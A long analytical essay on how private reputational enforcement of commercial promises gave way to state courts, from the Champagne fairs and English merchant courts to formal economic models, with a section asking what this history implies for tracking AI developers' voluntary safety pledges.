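# From Private Reputation to State Enforcement, and What the History Predicts for AI Safety Pledges

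## How reputation and law each make a promise hold

In a private reputational order, people keep their promises because others would learn of a breach and refuse to deal with the offender. State enforcement instead relies on courts, regulators and penalties backed by public force. Medieval merchants relied partly on reputation, though historians disagree about how private their courts were. American credit bureaus relied on it in the nineteenth century, when they collected reports on whether traders paid their debts, and accounting firms did in the twentieth, when they inspected one another's audits. In each case the state later took over part of the enforcement. Since 2023 private groups have kept comparable records of what artificial intelligence companies promised about safety and whether they did it.

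How long such record-keeping can last depends on something more basic, which is why anyone keeps a promise once it has become expensive.

### Two traders, and then many

Suppose a buyer pays a weaver in advance for good cloth. The weaver could save money by sending bad cloth, but he would lose the buyer. If the buyer's future orders are worth more to him than the saving on one bale, he sends good cloth, and the buyer doesn't need to believe he is honest. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, describe such a relationship as a bond. It is an asset, like a deposit, that the dishonest party forfeits.

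The bond is worth little when the two are unlikely to meet again. A buyer who passes through town once cannot threaten to withhold next year's order, because he was never going to place one. The weaver's later customers have to make the threat for him, by staying away when they hear what happened. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that self-interested people who keep changing partners can sustain cooperation in this way, since cheating one of them brings sanctions from the rest. Milgrom and colleagues reached a similar result for a community of traders, provided the traders know how others have behaved. On their account, the cost of producing and spreading that information is a bigger obstacle than the rarity of repeat meetings.

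### A worked example

Suppose a trader can gain 40 more today by cheating than by dealing honestly. Other traders shun a known cheat for one period and then take him back. Honest trade in the next period is worth 100 to the trader, but he discounts that period to 0.6 of today because he is impatient and might be out of business by then. Losing that trade therefore costs him 60 in today's terms.

If the chance that others find out is *p*, his expected loss is 60 × *p*. Cheating stops paying when that loss is at least 40, which means that *p* must be at least two thirds. The general condition is:

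gain from cheating ≤ chance of discovery × weight on the future × value of the lost trade

The threshold moves a good deal when the numbers change.

| Case | Gain from cheating | Loss if others find out | Chance of discovery needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The example as it stands | 40 | 60 | about 67% |
| Others shun the cheat for two periods | 40 | 96 | about 42% |
| Half of his trade carries on regardless | 40 | 30 | no chance is high enough |
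| The temptation is larger | 70 | 60 | no chance is high enough |
| A court adds a fine worth 100 today | 40 | 160 | 25% |

The 96 in the second row is 60 for the first lost period plus 36 for the second, which the trader discounts twice. In two of the rows, cheating is profitable even if everyone is certain to hear of it, so deterring the trader requires a larger penalty or a smaller temptation, not better publicity.

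### What reputation needs

A real trader faces a loss of 60 only if his community has a shared standard of what counts as a breach, a record of breaches, people who consult the record, and people who act on what they find.

The standard is easy to overlook because the word "cheat" implies a clear breach, and most commercial quarrels are less clear than that. The weaver says that the cloth was of ordinary quality for the price, and the buyer says that he ordered better. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the weaver cheated or the buyer is inventing a complaint to get his money back. If half of them side with the weaver, he keeps half of his trade. *Economic Governance today*, a note from SIOE, a society of institutional economists, treats this as a "clarity problem", separate from whether people have a reason to honour terms that everyone understands.

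A record of cheating depends on someone reporting it. The victim has already lost his money and, as Milgrom and colleagues observe, may see little point in spending more to document the fact. If victims keep quiet, the cheat profits just as he would if nobody kept a record. However, according to Almendares (2025) in *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, the surprising result of the 1990 paper is that traders need only adequate information, which is much less than complete information. It can be enough to know whether a person has an unpaid judgment against him.

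For reputation to work, someone also has to check a stranger's history. Checking takes time and perhaps a fee, and much of the benefit goes to other people, because regular checking deters cheats from targeting anyone. Each trader is therefore tempted to leave the checking to others.

Acting on the record is probably the hardest part, because a trader who joins a boycott loses a sale. Milgrom and colleagues note that traders will be reluctant to give up a deal they expect to profit from for the sake of a rule. A community can respond by also punishing those who break the boycott, and in theory this keeps the boycott in force. Traders also have a simpler motive to avoid a known cheat, which is to protect themselves, since a man who sent bad cloth to one buyer may well send it to the next. This motive explains much of why traders avoid cheats in ordinary commerce, but it disappears when the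 offender harms someone he would never have traded with.

### What a state adds, and what it lacks

The most obvious thing law adds to reputation is compulsion. A private judge can award only as much as the loser will pay to go on trading. In the example, a cheat will pay 50 to a private judge because exclusion would cost him 60, but if the judge asks for 80, he does better to walk away. A state, as Milgrom and colleagues point out, can seize the property of someone who resists payment, or jail him. It can therefore set penalties well above the value of the lost trade. With a fine of 100 on top of the boycott, a one-in-four chance of discovery is enough to deter cheating, as the last row of the table shows.

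Courts and regulators can also demand documents and question witnesses, which raises the chance that they discover a broken promise. A private record-keeper must rely on what victims volunteer, insiders leak and the offender chooses to publish.

The state often lacks knowledge of the trade. A wool merchant can assess a disputed bale by handling it, whereas a judge has to hear experts who disagree. The state is also slow. A merchant who hears a bad report can refuse the next order the same afternoon. By contrast, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015) explain in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* that in American enforcement against companies, news of misconduct and its penalties typically comes out in pieces, sometimes over several years. Cost also limits the state. Almendares argues that law influences everyday conduct less as lawsuits become more expensive, even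 where the offender is within easy reach of a court. A victim who would have to spend 50 to recover 40 will not sue, and the people who deal with him can work that out.

The two methods also combine, and Armour and colleagues measured how strongly. They examined penalties announced between 2001 and January 2011 by the Financial Services Authority, then Britain's financial regulator, and the London Stock Exchange. Both bodies normally kept an investigation secret until they had established the misconduct and fixed the penalty. Investors therefore learned everything on one day, and any fall in the company's value beyond the payment itself could serve as an estimate of the damage to its reputation. Of 341 announcements, the researchers kept the 83 that concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries, then dropped 43 for reasons such as an early leak or an unclear amount of compensation, leaving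 40.

Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines. They did not depend on the size of the fine, which suggests that investors were reacting more to the news of the misconduct than to the penalty. Most of the punishment was therefore private, but it depended on facts that a public body had uncovered and certified, and investors probably could not have found them alone.

### Safety pledges and the people they protect

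A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety pledge is a frontier developer's public promise about testing, security, disclosure or restraint that no law required at the time. For example, a developer might promise to test each new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to publish the results before release. A pledge tracker is a private group, such as a nonprofit organisation or academic team, that records or scores whether developers keep these promises.

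A tracker can supply the record, and it can partly supply a standard by deciding how to score vague promises. It is less certain that a tracker can meet the remaining needs. In a merchant community, people who consulted the record were usually about to trade with the person named in it and could refuse, whereas most readers of a tracker's scores have no deal with the scored company to call off.

The trouble is that the pledge protects members of the public who may never have bought anything from the developer. A company that pays for an AI model to write software wants software that works, and the software works just as well if the developer skipped the promised test for biological weapons. In the terms of the example, the value of the lost trade falls towards zero, so it hardly matters how reliably a tracker uncovers the breach.

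Evidence from other industries suggests that reputation weakens in just this situation. Armour and colleagues found large share-price losses when misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When the victims were third parties, such as other participants in the market or people harmed by money laundering, the announcement had no measurable effect on the share price. The study split only forty cases between these two groups, so this null result would be weak evidence by itself. Pollution offers a separate test, since its victims are often a plant's neighbours and not its customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost market value, but by about as much as the legal penalties cost them, which leaves little of the loss to attribute to reputation. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in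 *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, reproduced the result on the original data and again found no significant reputational penalty, on average, in more recent cases.

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Armour and his co-authors concluded that regulatory penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties, because customers will not punish the firm for those harms.

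How far this applies to AI is uncertain. All these studies concern publicly traded companies that violated the law, whereas a developer that breaks a pledge may have broken no law. Share prices also reflect what investors expect, which can differ from what customers or staff later do. And some of a developer's partners might act on the public's behalf. Engineers can resign, a government can buy from a competitor, and an investor may fear that one scandal will bring regulation on the whole industry. Some pledges, such as promises to secure customers' data, protect customers directly, and reputation ought to work better for those. Still, a developer will probably lose less by breaking a promise to the public than by breaking one to its clients.

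### Three outcomes for a private order

A private order that works at least partly can have one of three outcomes once a state becomes able and willing to do the same job.

Public courts or regulators can replace a private body by taking over both the judging and the punishing, after which the private body closes or ceases to matter. Milgrom and colleagues describe roughly this end for the law merchant (the rules and summary procedures applied to traders' disputes in medieval and early modern Europe). They attribute it to cost, since traders no longer have to pay to stay informed about one another once a state can seize property.

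Another is absorption, in which the state takes over, or helps enforce, rules that a private body used to enforce alone. Absorption can produce a hybrid regime, where private bodies still set standards, rate or inspect, but under legal duties and public supervision. The state need not take on all four needs at once. A statute can define a breach and require companies to disclose what they have done, while leaving private raters to read the disclosures and customers to react. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2020), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, give one theoretical reason to expect mixtures. In their model, combining official punishment with community sanctions works best when the official enforcer is weak, while a strong enforcer does better without the community's help.

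The last possibility is survival, in which the private body continues to set its own rules, keep its own record and rely on its members to shun offenders, and no law obliges anyone to take part. The evidence on third-party harm suggests that private enforcement survives mainly where the people harmed by a breach can also withdraw their business. AI safety pledges don't fit that description well, but a weak private order may last a long time if no legislature acts. If one does act, it may find the trackers' records useful. It is therefore unclear whether private tracking of these pledges will last, give way to law or become part of that law.

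## Merchant disputes from the medieval fairs to the English common-law courts

Economists and lawyers who think that traders can police themselves often cite the merchants of medieval Europe. In the usual account, merchants who travelled from fair to fair could not rely on local lords for justice, so they developed their own customs, which were much the same everywhere. When two merchants quarrelled, others judged the case quickly. The loser obeyed because traders would otherwise refuse to deal with him. As kings grew stronger, royal courts took over the disputes and the rules.

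Foster (2005), in *Foundation Myth as Legal Formant*, retold this account as a fairy tale in which the nation-state suppresses a golden age that is later reborn in modern arbitration. The account is still in circulation. In December 2025, Almendares used the law merchant as the motivating example of trade without effective enforcement.

Historians have tested the account by asking who ran the courts, whose rules they applied and what happened to a merchant who ignored them.

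### The courts at the Champagne fairs

Champagne, a county east of Paris, held six fairs a year in four towns. Each fair lasted about six weeks, so trade there was almost continuous. Flemish and French merchants brought cloth and wool, and Italians and Provençals brought spices and luxuries. The fairs were the centre of European trade for much of the thirteenth century. Milgrom and colleagues set their model of private judges there.

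In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) reexamined the charters, recorded cases and older histories and found no private judges. The counts who ruled Champagne ran four tiers of courts and added a special court for the fairs. Towns and religious houses ran other courts under rights the counts had granted them.

| Court | Who ran it | Whose cases it heard |
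| --- | --- | --- |
| Jours de Troyes | The count's highest tribunal | Important cases, and appeals from below |
| Bailiffs' courts | Four officers of the count | Nobles, religious houses and foreign merchants |
| Provosts' courts | The count's officers, 54 of them in 1285 | Commoners, and minor disputes at the fairs |
| Village courts | Mayors whom the provosts appointed | Villagers |
| Fair-wardens' court | Special officials of the count | Parties to contracts and debts from the fairs |
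| Town courts | Mayors of three of the fair towns | Townspeople, and visiting merchants who chose to go there |
| Church courts | A priory at Provins and an abbey at Lagny | Anyone with a dispute on certain days of the fair |

The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had described as private judges, first appear in a record of 1174, which required them to proclaim a rule on weights and measures at the start of each fair. By the 1220s they sat as a court throughout the fair, and the first contract they are known to have witnessed dates from 1225. By the 1260s they could fine merchants, seize their goods and imprison them. Parties could appeal the wardens' decisions to a higher court. In 1306, for example, a Genoese merchant took his claim against another Italian to the Parlement of Paris, the French king's court of appeal, after the wardens had dismissed it.

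Merchants could also choose among courts. A charter of 1252 for the town of Provins put visiting merchants under the count's officers but let them use the mayor's court instead. The town kept the first 20 sols of the fines from foreign merchants, and the count took the rest. Court fees were the towns' only regular income, so mayors had a reason to attract cases. Their courts sometimes held as many as 46 sessions a year. The priory at Provins was known for quick judgments and modest fees, and it had so many cases that it customarily sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction. Edwards and Ogilvie think that this competition encouraged impartial judgments. The records can't show that directly, but they show that foreigners used the town courts when they could have gone to the count's.

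At the Champagne fairs, the count's officials imposed exclusion from trade, although the usual account treats it as a sanction that merchants imposed themselves. After about 1260, a creditor whose debtor had left the county could ask the fair wardens to write to the authorities where the debtor had gone. If at least three letters failed, the wardens could threaten to bar merchants from that place from the fairs and seize their goods for the debt.

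In a case of 1299–1300, the wardens asked the mayor of London to arrest a Florentine who owed 1,600 livres to a merchant from Prato. The mayor heard the Florentine's account and concluded that he owed nothing. The wardens then threatened to ban the merchants of London, the city whose court had refused to collect the debt. If such bans were pressure that merchant communities put on one another, as the economist Avner Greif has interpreted them, one would expect the wardens to threaten the Florentines instead.

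The ban was a clumsy tool. Authorities in London delayed responding to the wardens for seven years, and those in Florence once replied that they were too busy to deal with an unpaid debt. There is also no evidence that anyone used a ban to enforce an ordinary merchant's contract before 1260, when the fairs had already flourished for about eighty years.

Edwards and Ogilvie suggest that a debtor who had got safely home in, say, 1220 would still pay because he wanted to come back. The courts could catch him if he returned, so keeping the money meant giving up the best market in Europe for good. This is the weaver's calculation again, except that fear of a court would keep the debtor away, whatever other traders thought of him. Edwards and Ogilvie also accept that informal reputation very probably worked alongside the courts.

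It is hard to say how much reputation contributed to enforcement. The evidence is largely charters and scattered cases, much of it from after 1225, and nobody can count the debts that merchants paid simply to protect their good name. But the argument of Milgrom and colleagues depends on public enforcement being absent, not just on reputation playing a role, and the documents are hard to reconcile with that absence.

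The end of the fairs doesn't fit the usual account either, because no royal court replaced a private one. Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, and Philip IV took money from the visiting merchants and targeted them in his conflict with Flanders. In January 1297 his officials arrested all the Flemish merchants at the Lagny fair and sold their goods. Tax revenue from the five best-documented fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–9 and about 1,760 around 1310. A ruler with the power to enforce contracts could also confiscate goods, and the merchants' main defence was to trade elsewhere, such as in Bruges.

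### Whether merchants shared one law

Kadens (2015), in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, argues that merchants had made no uniform body of rules for public officials to apply. The phrase *lex mercatoria*, Latin for "law merchant", has been found only in England, and only from the late thirteenth century onward. It referred mainly to procedure, such as faster hearings and looser rules of proof. The best-known treatise on it, in the Little Red Book of Bristol, explains how fair, market and port courts should proceed but does not discuss the substance of commercial law. Kadens also searched merchants' manuals in six languages and found nothing like a body of customary sales law for long-distance traders.

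Customs probably differed from place to place. Dyble (2025), in *The Twentieth-Century Origins of the Medieval Lex Mercatoria Thesis*, reports the historians' argument that people usually define a custom after the event, and in local terms. Two towns may agree that a seller must deliver sound cloth and still disagree about how long the buyer has to complain. In the Carta Mercatoria, a royal charter of 1303, the king promised foreign merchants speedy justice by the law merchant and ordered officials to investigate contracts by the customs of the fair or town where the parties had made them.

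Kadens doubts that merchants needed a uniform law, because they had a well-developed trading infrastructure and local governments that protected their rights. A foreigner who didn't know a town's customs could hire a broker who did. In an earlier article, *Order within Law, Variety within Custom* (2004), she argued that merchant customs worked within public police power and might have failed without it.

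The best English evidence comes from St Ives in Huntingdonshire, where fourteen of the fair court's annual rolls from between 1270 and 1324 survive. *The 'Law Merchant' and the Fair Court of St. Ives* (Sachs, 2002), an undergraduate thesis that Sachs later revised for a law journal, begins with a case from 1293. William of Abingdon sued William Martin for £11 owed to John of Abingdon, a London cloth merchant. Martin first challenged the plaintiff's right to represent John. Two days later he produced a paper in which John supposedly confirmed receiving the money. The plaintiff called it a forgery and asked for a jury. Martin replied that nobody may contest another person's deed. The court agreed and fined the plaintiff for a false claim.

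Sachs thinks the paper was almost certainly forged, because John was sixty miles away and Martin had not mentioned it at the first hearing. If so, Martin was relying on a technical rule that he expected the court to follow. Merchants guided only by good faith would presumably have wanted to examine the paper.

The court belonged to the abbot of Ramsey, who held the fair under a royal grant of 1110. His men seized the goods of absent defendants and took people to jail, and his treasury received the fines. Merchants helped give judgment, but so did unfree tenants in the courts of ordinary manors. Sachs adds in a later article, *From St. Ives to Cyberspace* (2005), that commercial customs and substantive rules varied significantly between English towns and fairs.

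Defenders of the law merchant have several replies. Harold Berman, an American legal historian, conceded "differences of detail" but held that merchants had created the basic concepts of Western commercial law. William Mitchell, whose 1904 essay Berman drew on, pointed to new devices such as insurance and the transferable bill of exchange. Leon Trakman puts more weight on self-government. According to *Spontaneous Order & the Law Merchant*, a summary of his work on a libertarian website, he holds that merchants became able to run their own affairs on the basis of good faith and reciprocity.

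The claim about invention is the strongest of these, and it doesn't require private courts, because merchants could devise a new kind of document and ask a public court to enforce it. Dyble objects that Mitchell treated centuries of gradual innovation as proof that a coherent body of law existed at a particular time.

Another possible defence is that the history hardly matters, because the economic model shows that private enforcement could have worked. Dyble cites the legal scholar Ralf Michaels, who thinks these writers use the medieval past as a kind of thought experiment. That may be reasonable, but a thought experiment cannot show how a private order fares once a state gets involved. The merchants can help answer that question only if their private order really existed.

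### Fair courts and staple courts in England

Historians can use English records to follow merchants' disputes from local courts in the thirteenth century to the central royal courts in the eighteenth. The court of a fair was called a piepowder court, from the French for "dusty feet". According to Bane's *From Holt and Mansfield to Story to Llewellyn and Mentschikoff* (1983), the right to hold one came with the royal grant of the fair, and either the lord's steward or the town's mayor or bailiff presided.

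Merchant courts appealed to traders because they were fast. At Colchester in 1458, a creditor sued at eight in the morning, won by default at noon and had the debtor's goods seized by four. These courts also enforced informal agreements at a time when, according to Bane, the common-law courts required a written document under seal.

Merchants had real influence in the fair courts, but their decisions were not final. A statute of 1477, quoted in Holdsworth's *The Development of the Law Merchant and Its Courts* (1907), describes the merchants at a fair as trying its disputes. But Baker's *The Law Merchant and the Common Law Before 1700* (1979) cites a ruling of 1466 that the steward was the judge, which meant that a higher court could correct his errors. By 1500 most cities and boroughs also had a recorder, or legal officer, from the Inns of Court, where common lawyers trained.

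Royal judges had dealt with merchants' rules from early on. In 1278 a royal command required justices at Winchester to give swift justice by the law merchant in a dispute that, according to Bane, concerned wool that did not match its sample. Baker lists similar orders over the next half-century, and in five of the cases the court used a jury of merchants.

The Statute of the Staple of 1353 created courts closer to those in the usual account. It confined dealings in wool, leather, lead and tin to some fifteen towns in England, Wales and Ireland. In each town, a mayor who was required to know the law merchant sat with two constables. Two foreign merchants assisted them, one chosen by the foreign merchants from the north and one by those from the south. Disputes involving foreigners went to a mixed jury, and difficult cases went to the king's Chancellor and Council. The ordinary royal courts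 had no jurisdiction except over freehold land and felonies.

The staple courts were closer to a hybrid regime than to a private one. Merchants shaped the judgments, and the courts applied the law merchant in place of the common law, but the crown had set them up, partly to make customs duties easier to collect. Holdsworth adds that the crown found it easier to negotiate money from foreign merchants in return for protection than to get it from Parliament.

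### Debts with public force behind them

Much medieval trade ran on credit, and a seller who had handed over his cloth needed a way to make the buyer pay. A statute of 1283, usually called Acton Burnell, let a creditor bring his debtor before a mayor, who entered the debt on an official roll. If the debtor missed the payment date, the mayor could order the sale of his goods without a lawsuit to prove the debt. Under the harsher Statute of Merchants of 1285, a defaulter went to prison at once. If he had still not paid after three months, his creditor could take over his lands until their income cleared the debt. The Statute of the Staple provided a similar procedure in the staple towns.

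Registration dealt with two weaknesses of reputation. The creditor didn't have to convince other traders that he was the honest party, because the debtor had admitted the debt in advance. He also didn't need them to join a boycott. These statutes are probably the clearest early example in England of a state enforcing promises that traders had made among themselves, and they date from a period when merchants are usually said to have still governed themselves.

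### Admiralty and the common-law courts

Seaport courts handled most early maritime disputes, and at Padstow and Lostwithiel they sat on the shore at tide time. A central Admiralty court emerged in the mid-fourteenth century, for reasons Holdsworth considers largely diplomatic. Foreign merchants who had lost goods to pirates often could not get justice from an English jury, and the crown then faced expensive claims for compensation. Many ports were reluctant to give up their cases and obtained charters exempting them from the Admiralty. In 1570 Elizabeth I complained that the London mayor's court was encroaching on the Admiralty's jurisdiction.

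Admiralty judges, who had studied Roman and church law at university, enforced bills of exchange in foreign trade. A bill of exchange is a written order to someone to pay a sum of money. With one, a London merchant could pay a banker at home, and the banker's correspondent in Antwerp would pay the merchant's supplier there, so no one had to carry coins across the sea.

The common-law courts, the king's ordinary courts, had no jurisdiction over contracts made abroad. Lawyers got round this with the fiction that the foreign place was in England. Baker cites cases from the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries in which they pleaded that the French ports of Harfleur and Calais were in Kent.

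Bane dates the decisive change to 1613, when Sir Edward Coke became Chief Justice of the King's Bench and the common-law courts began to claim commercial cases generally, drawing them away from the fair and staple courts. Common lawyers attacked the Admiralty's jurisdiction in the same period. Partly in response, writers such as the merchant Gerard Malynes, in 1622, described the law merchant as common to all nations. If that was true, courts in the Roman-law tradition, such as the Admiralty, had a better claim to apply it. The idea of a universal merchant law therefore owes a good deal to a dispute over which public court should hear commercial cases.

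Merchants had been suing in the King's Bench well before Coke. Baker cites commercial actions there from 1542 and a cluster from 1600. He also prints a note of 1538 in which John Barne of London promised to pay £44 13s. 4d. in Flemish money to Markes Colynes of Antwerp, or to whoever brought the bill.

In the seventeenth century, a merchant who sued at common law on a bill of exchange usually had to plead a custom. The custom had to be ancient and limited to a place or a class of people, since a custom of the whole kingdom was simply the common law. Lawyers therefore pleaded a custom of merchants in a particular place, usually London, and had to prove it again in each new case. The customs they pleaded gradually became broader. In a case of 1612 the custom bound only merchants, but by 1689 it bound "merchants and others", so a person outside trade could be liable on a bill.

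### Holt and the promissory note

Sir John Holt, Chief Justice of the King's Bench from 1689 until shortly before his death in 1710, made this easier. He accepted some of the better-known customs without fresh proof and took advice from special juries of merchants on others. He once invited all the prominent merchants of London to advise him on a question about bills of exchange.

In a 1698 case, a man lost a bank bill payable to himself or to the bearer, and the finder sold it to an unsuspecting buyer. Holt held that the loser could not recover its value from the buyer, because the course of trade gave an honest purchaser the right to such a bill.

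Holt would not extend this treatment to promissory notes. A promissory note is a person's own promise to pay, whereas a bill of exchange orders someone else to pay. London goldsmiths gave promissory notes to customers who deposited money with them, and merchants passed the notes from hand to hand. In *Clerke v Martin* (1702), Holt complained that the bankers of Lombard Street were trying to give laws to the judges of Westminster Hall.

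*Buller v Crips* (1703) concerned a note payable to "John Smith, or order". Smith had signed it over to someone else, who sued the man who wrote it. Two London merchants told Holt that they often made such notes and treated them like bills of exchange. Holt refused to treat them that way, reasoning that merchants did not need transferable notes when they could use bills.

Bankers and merchants then went to Parliament. The Promissory Notes Act of 1704 made notes transferable in the same way as inland bills, according to the custom of merchants. Merchants already followed this custom daily, but it gave them no legal claim against a stranger who refused to pay. They wanted the state to adopt their rule, which a judge had refused to do.

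### Mansfield's special juries

William Murray, Lord Mansfield, who was Chief Justice from 1756 to 1788, adopted merchant practice without such pressure. He asked special juries of merchants what the practice of their trade was, then treated the answer as a rule of law for later cases. He often invited the jurymen to dinner, and they considered it an honour to serve. His speed helped draw business from rival courts. His notebooks contain more actions on promissory notes, which Holt had rejected, than on bills of exchange, so the notes were by then ordinary business.

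*Peacock v Rhodes* (1781) shows how a settled rule helped a trader. The payee of a bill of exchange had signed it on the back, so it could pass from hand to hand. A thief stole the bill, and a stranger then used it to buy cloth from Peacock, a shopkeeper in Scarborough. When the bill went unpaid, Peacock sued the people who had issued it.

A buyer ordinarily gets no better right than the seller had, and a thief has none, but Mansfield held that this principle did not apply. Someone who takes over an ordinary debt takes it with all its defects, but Bane quotes Mansfield as saying that if the same were true of bills and notes, "it would stop their currency". Peacock won because he had taken the bill honestly and given value for it.

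In a system of private reputation, Peacock would have needed to ask who the stranger was and whether he had cheated anyone. Under Mansfield's rule, Peacock only had to act honestly and trust the names on the paper. The rule put the loss on the victim of the theft, who could no longer demand payment from the issuers. Merchants had evidently accepted that risk in exchange for paper that people would take from someone they didn't know.

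### What the common law took over

According to Holdsworth, the special merchant courts decayed and the common-law system absorbed their law. The common-law courts kept only part of the fairs' procedure. Merchants still sat as jurors, but the presiding judge was now trained in law rather than trade, and a creditor could no longer expect to sue and seize goods on the same day.

Baker doubts that there was a separate body of rules for the common law to absorb. In Dyble's summary of his account, Mansfield took matters that judges had previously left to the common sense of juries and turned them into legal principles. Suppose a merchant waits ten days before telling the issuer that a bill has gone unpaid. Juries might disagree about whether the delay is reasonable. Once a court has settled the limit as a matter of law, both merchants know the answer before trial.

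The drawback was that merchants could no longer easily change the rule. Baker cites *Edie v East India Company* (1760) for the principle that usage cannot extend or override the law merchant. By 1800 Edward Christian, an editor of Blackstone's *Commentaries*, could write that "Merchants ought to take their law from the courts", and not the other way round.

English history has only limited examples of the state taking over a purely private system of rules. The Act of 1704 comes close, since it gave legal force to a practice that had depended on bankers' and merchants' willingness to honour it. The fair and staple courts are not examples of this, because they already had public authority.

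Over the longer term, merchant disputes moved slowly and incompletely from many local courts, in some of which merchants helped to judge, to a few central ones. Parliament did not abolish most of the ports' local Admiralty courts until 1835, and when Holdsworth wrote, Bristol still had a court with a piepowder branch that sat during the fair. We therefore need to explain why merchants increasingly took their disputes to distant judges who had to learn the trade from them, when judges in nearby courts already knew it.

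## Two economic explanations of why courts displaced merchant reputation

Economists have proposed two main reasons why merchants moved to public courts. According to Milgrom and colleagues, a state that could compel payment saved traders the effort of keeping informed about one another. Masten and Prüfer (2014), in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions*, argue that trade changed, with more of it taking place between people whom reputation could not keep honest. A simpler, competing explanation is that kings became strong enough to take over enforcement.

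### Paying to check a stranger's record

Milgrom and colleagues start with a case in which reputation cannot work. In each period, traders deal with someone they have never met and whose past they don't know. If both deal honestly, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns α, which is more than 1, and the honest partner loses β. If both cheat, neither earns anything. Since future partners won't know what a trader did, each trader does best by cheating, and honest trade never starts.

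They then add a judge who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Each period has six steps:

1. Each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether his partner has an unpaid judgment. Both partners learn who asked and what the answer was.
2. They trade, and each deals honestly or cheats.
3. A victim may appeal to the judge, at a cost of C, but only if he paid for a query first.
4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim J.
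5. The cheat pays or refuses. Paying costs him f(J), which can be more than J because he may have to sell land or stock at a loss.
6. The judge records any judgment that the cheat has not paid.

Nobody can force the cheat to pay at the fifth step. However, later partners will query his record, find the unpaid judgment and refuse to deal honestly with him, so he loses all his future profits. A trader with a clean record earns 1 − Q in each later period. If δ is the weight he gives to the next period relative to this one, those profits are worth (1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) to him today. Honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader gains by being the only one to depart from it, when:

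(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ the larger of α − 1 and f(C)

The first inequality means the cheat would rather pay the judgment than lose his future trade. The second means the judgment is at least as large as his gain from cheating, and at least as large as what the victim spent on the appeal.

In the paper's most extreme numerical example, a trader earns 7 by cheating an honest partner. A query costs a third, an appeal costs 3, and half the value of any payment from the cheat to the victim is lost in the transfer. When δ, which measures traders' patience, is 0.9, a clean record is worth two thirds times nine, or 6. A judgment that costs the cheat 6 therefore cancels his gain, and he is just willing to pay it. The victim receives 3, which covers his appeal. If δ were 0.8, a clean record would be worth only about 2.7, so the cheat would ignore the judgment and give up future trade.

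The query also gives traders a private reason to check on strangers, which they might otherwise leave to others. A trader who has not queried cannot appeal, and his partner, who knows this, will cheat him. When everyone follows these rules, nobody cheats, so nobody appeals or pays a judgment. The only cost traders bear is Q, which they pay every period.

The judge might be dishonest too. Milgrom and colleagues consider a judge who threatens to report a false unpaid judgment unless an honest trader bribes him. Even if the trader can't warn anyone, he may refuse, because he expects a judge who has taken one bribe from him to demand more. The judge then loses his fee for the query, so he gains nothing from the threat. This works only if the trader is patient enough not to pay the bribe, cheat his partner and abandon his record. That takes slightly more patience than before, with a δ of about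 0.91 in the example. It seems harder to stop a judge from taking money to hide a real unpaid judgment, and Milgrom and colleagues leave that problem unsolved.

### What compulsion saves

Once courts can compel payment, traders can stop paying for queries, which in the example above would save each trader a third of his profit on every honest deal. On Milgrom and colleagues' account, merchants could already enforce their contracts, so they conclude that state enforcement mattered because it was cheaper.

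They add that the total saving would have become substantial as trade grew in the late Middle Ages. But the volume of trade alone doesn't determine which system is cheaper, because a query takes the same third of the profit in a small market as in a large one. Growth makes public courts relatively cheaper if they have large fixed costs, such as judges' salaries and jails. If those come to 1,000 a year, for instance, public courts are cheaper once traders would otherwise make more than 3,000 queries. The argument also depends on public and private judging costing about the same, and on rulers being able to collect taxes efficiently. They acknowledge that a full comparison would have to include corruption among state officials.

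None of this identifies which kinds of trade would move to the courts. The economist Oliver Williamson complained in 1991 that nobody had described the transactions for which the private system worked, or explained why it broke down. Masten and Prüfer wrote their paper to answer that criticism.

### Near and distant traders

Masten and Prüfer place traders around a circle, a device they borrow from the economist Avinash Dixit. The distance X between two traders runs from 0 to 1 and can represent physical distance or differences in language, knowledge or family. Traders who are close together are more likely to meet, and news of a breach is more likely to reach people close to the victim.

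The value of a deal also depends on distance. Every payoff is multiplied by e^(θX), where e is about 2.72. If θ is positive, distant deals are worth more, perhaps because each place produces something the other lacks. If θ is negative, the best deals are local, as they would be when roads are dangerous and ships are small. At θ = 1, a deal at the greatest possible distance is worth 2.72 times as much as a deal with a next-door neighbour.

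Before the multiplier, a trader earns h if both partners cooperate and w if he cheats a partner who cooperates. If his partner cheats him, he gets l, which is a loss. No pair of traders ever meets twice. A victim reports the breach, and if the cheat's next partner has heard about it, he refuses to deal. Let L(X) be the value today of the trade that the cheat can expect to lose in this way. Reputation keeps him honest if:

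L(X) ≥ (w − h)e^(θX)

The courts in the model can compel payment, but they understand the trade less well than merchants do. A victim with a valid claim manages to prove it with probability τ, and then receives damages of D. A lawsuit costs the plaintiff c and the defendant g, whoever wins. The victim sues only if his expected award, τD, is at least c. The prospect of a suit deters the cheat only if τD and g together are at least as much as he gains by cheating. Courts therefore keep traders honest if:

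D ≥ max{c, (w − h)e^(θX) − g}/τ

where "max" means the larger of the two amounts.

Masten and Prüfer assume that damages leave the victim as well off as honest performance would have, so D equals (h − l)e^(θX). In their numerical example, w is 1.4, h is 1, l is −0.5, c is 1 and τ is 0.45. The expected award is then 0.675e^(θX), while the gain from cheating is 0.4e^(θX). Anyone who expects to be sued will therefore deal honestly, even if defending the suit costs him nothing.

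But the victim may not sue. His expected award covers the 1 he spends on suing only if the multiplier is at least about 1.48. At θ = 1, this requires a distance of at least 0.39. A victim at a distance of 0.2 would spend 1 to win about 0.82 on average, so he doesn't sue, and his partner could have predicted this.

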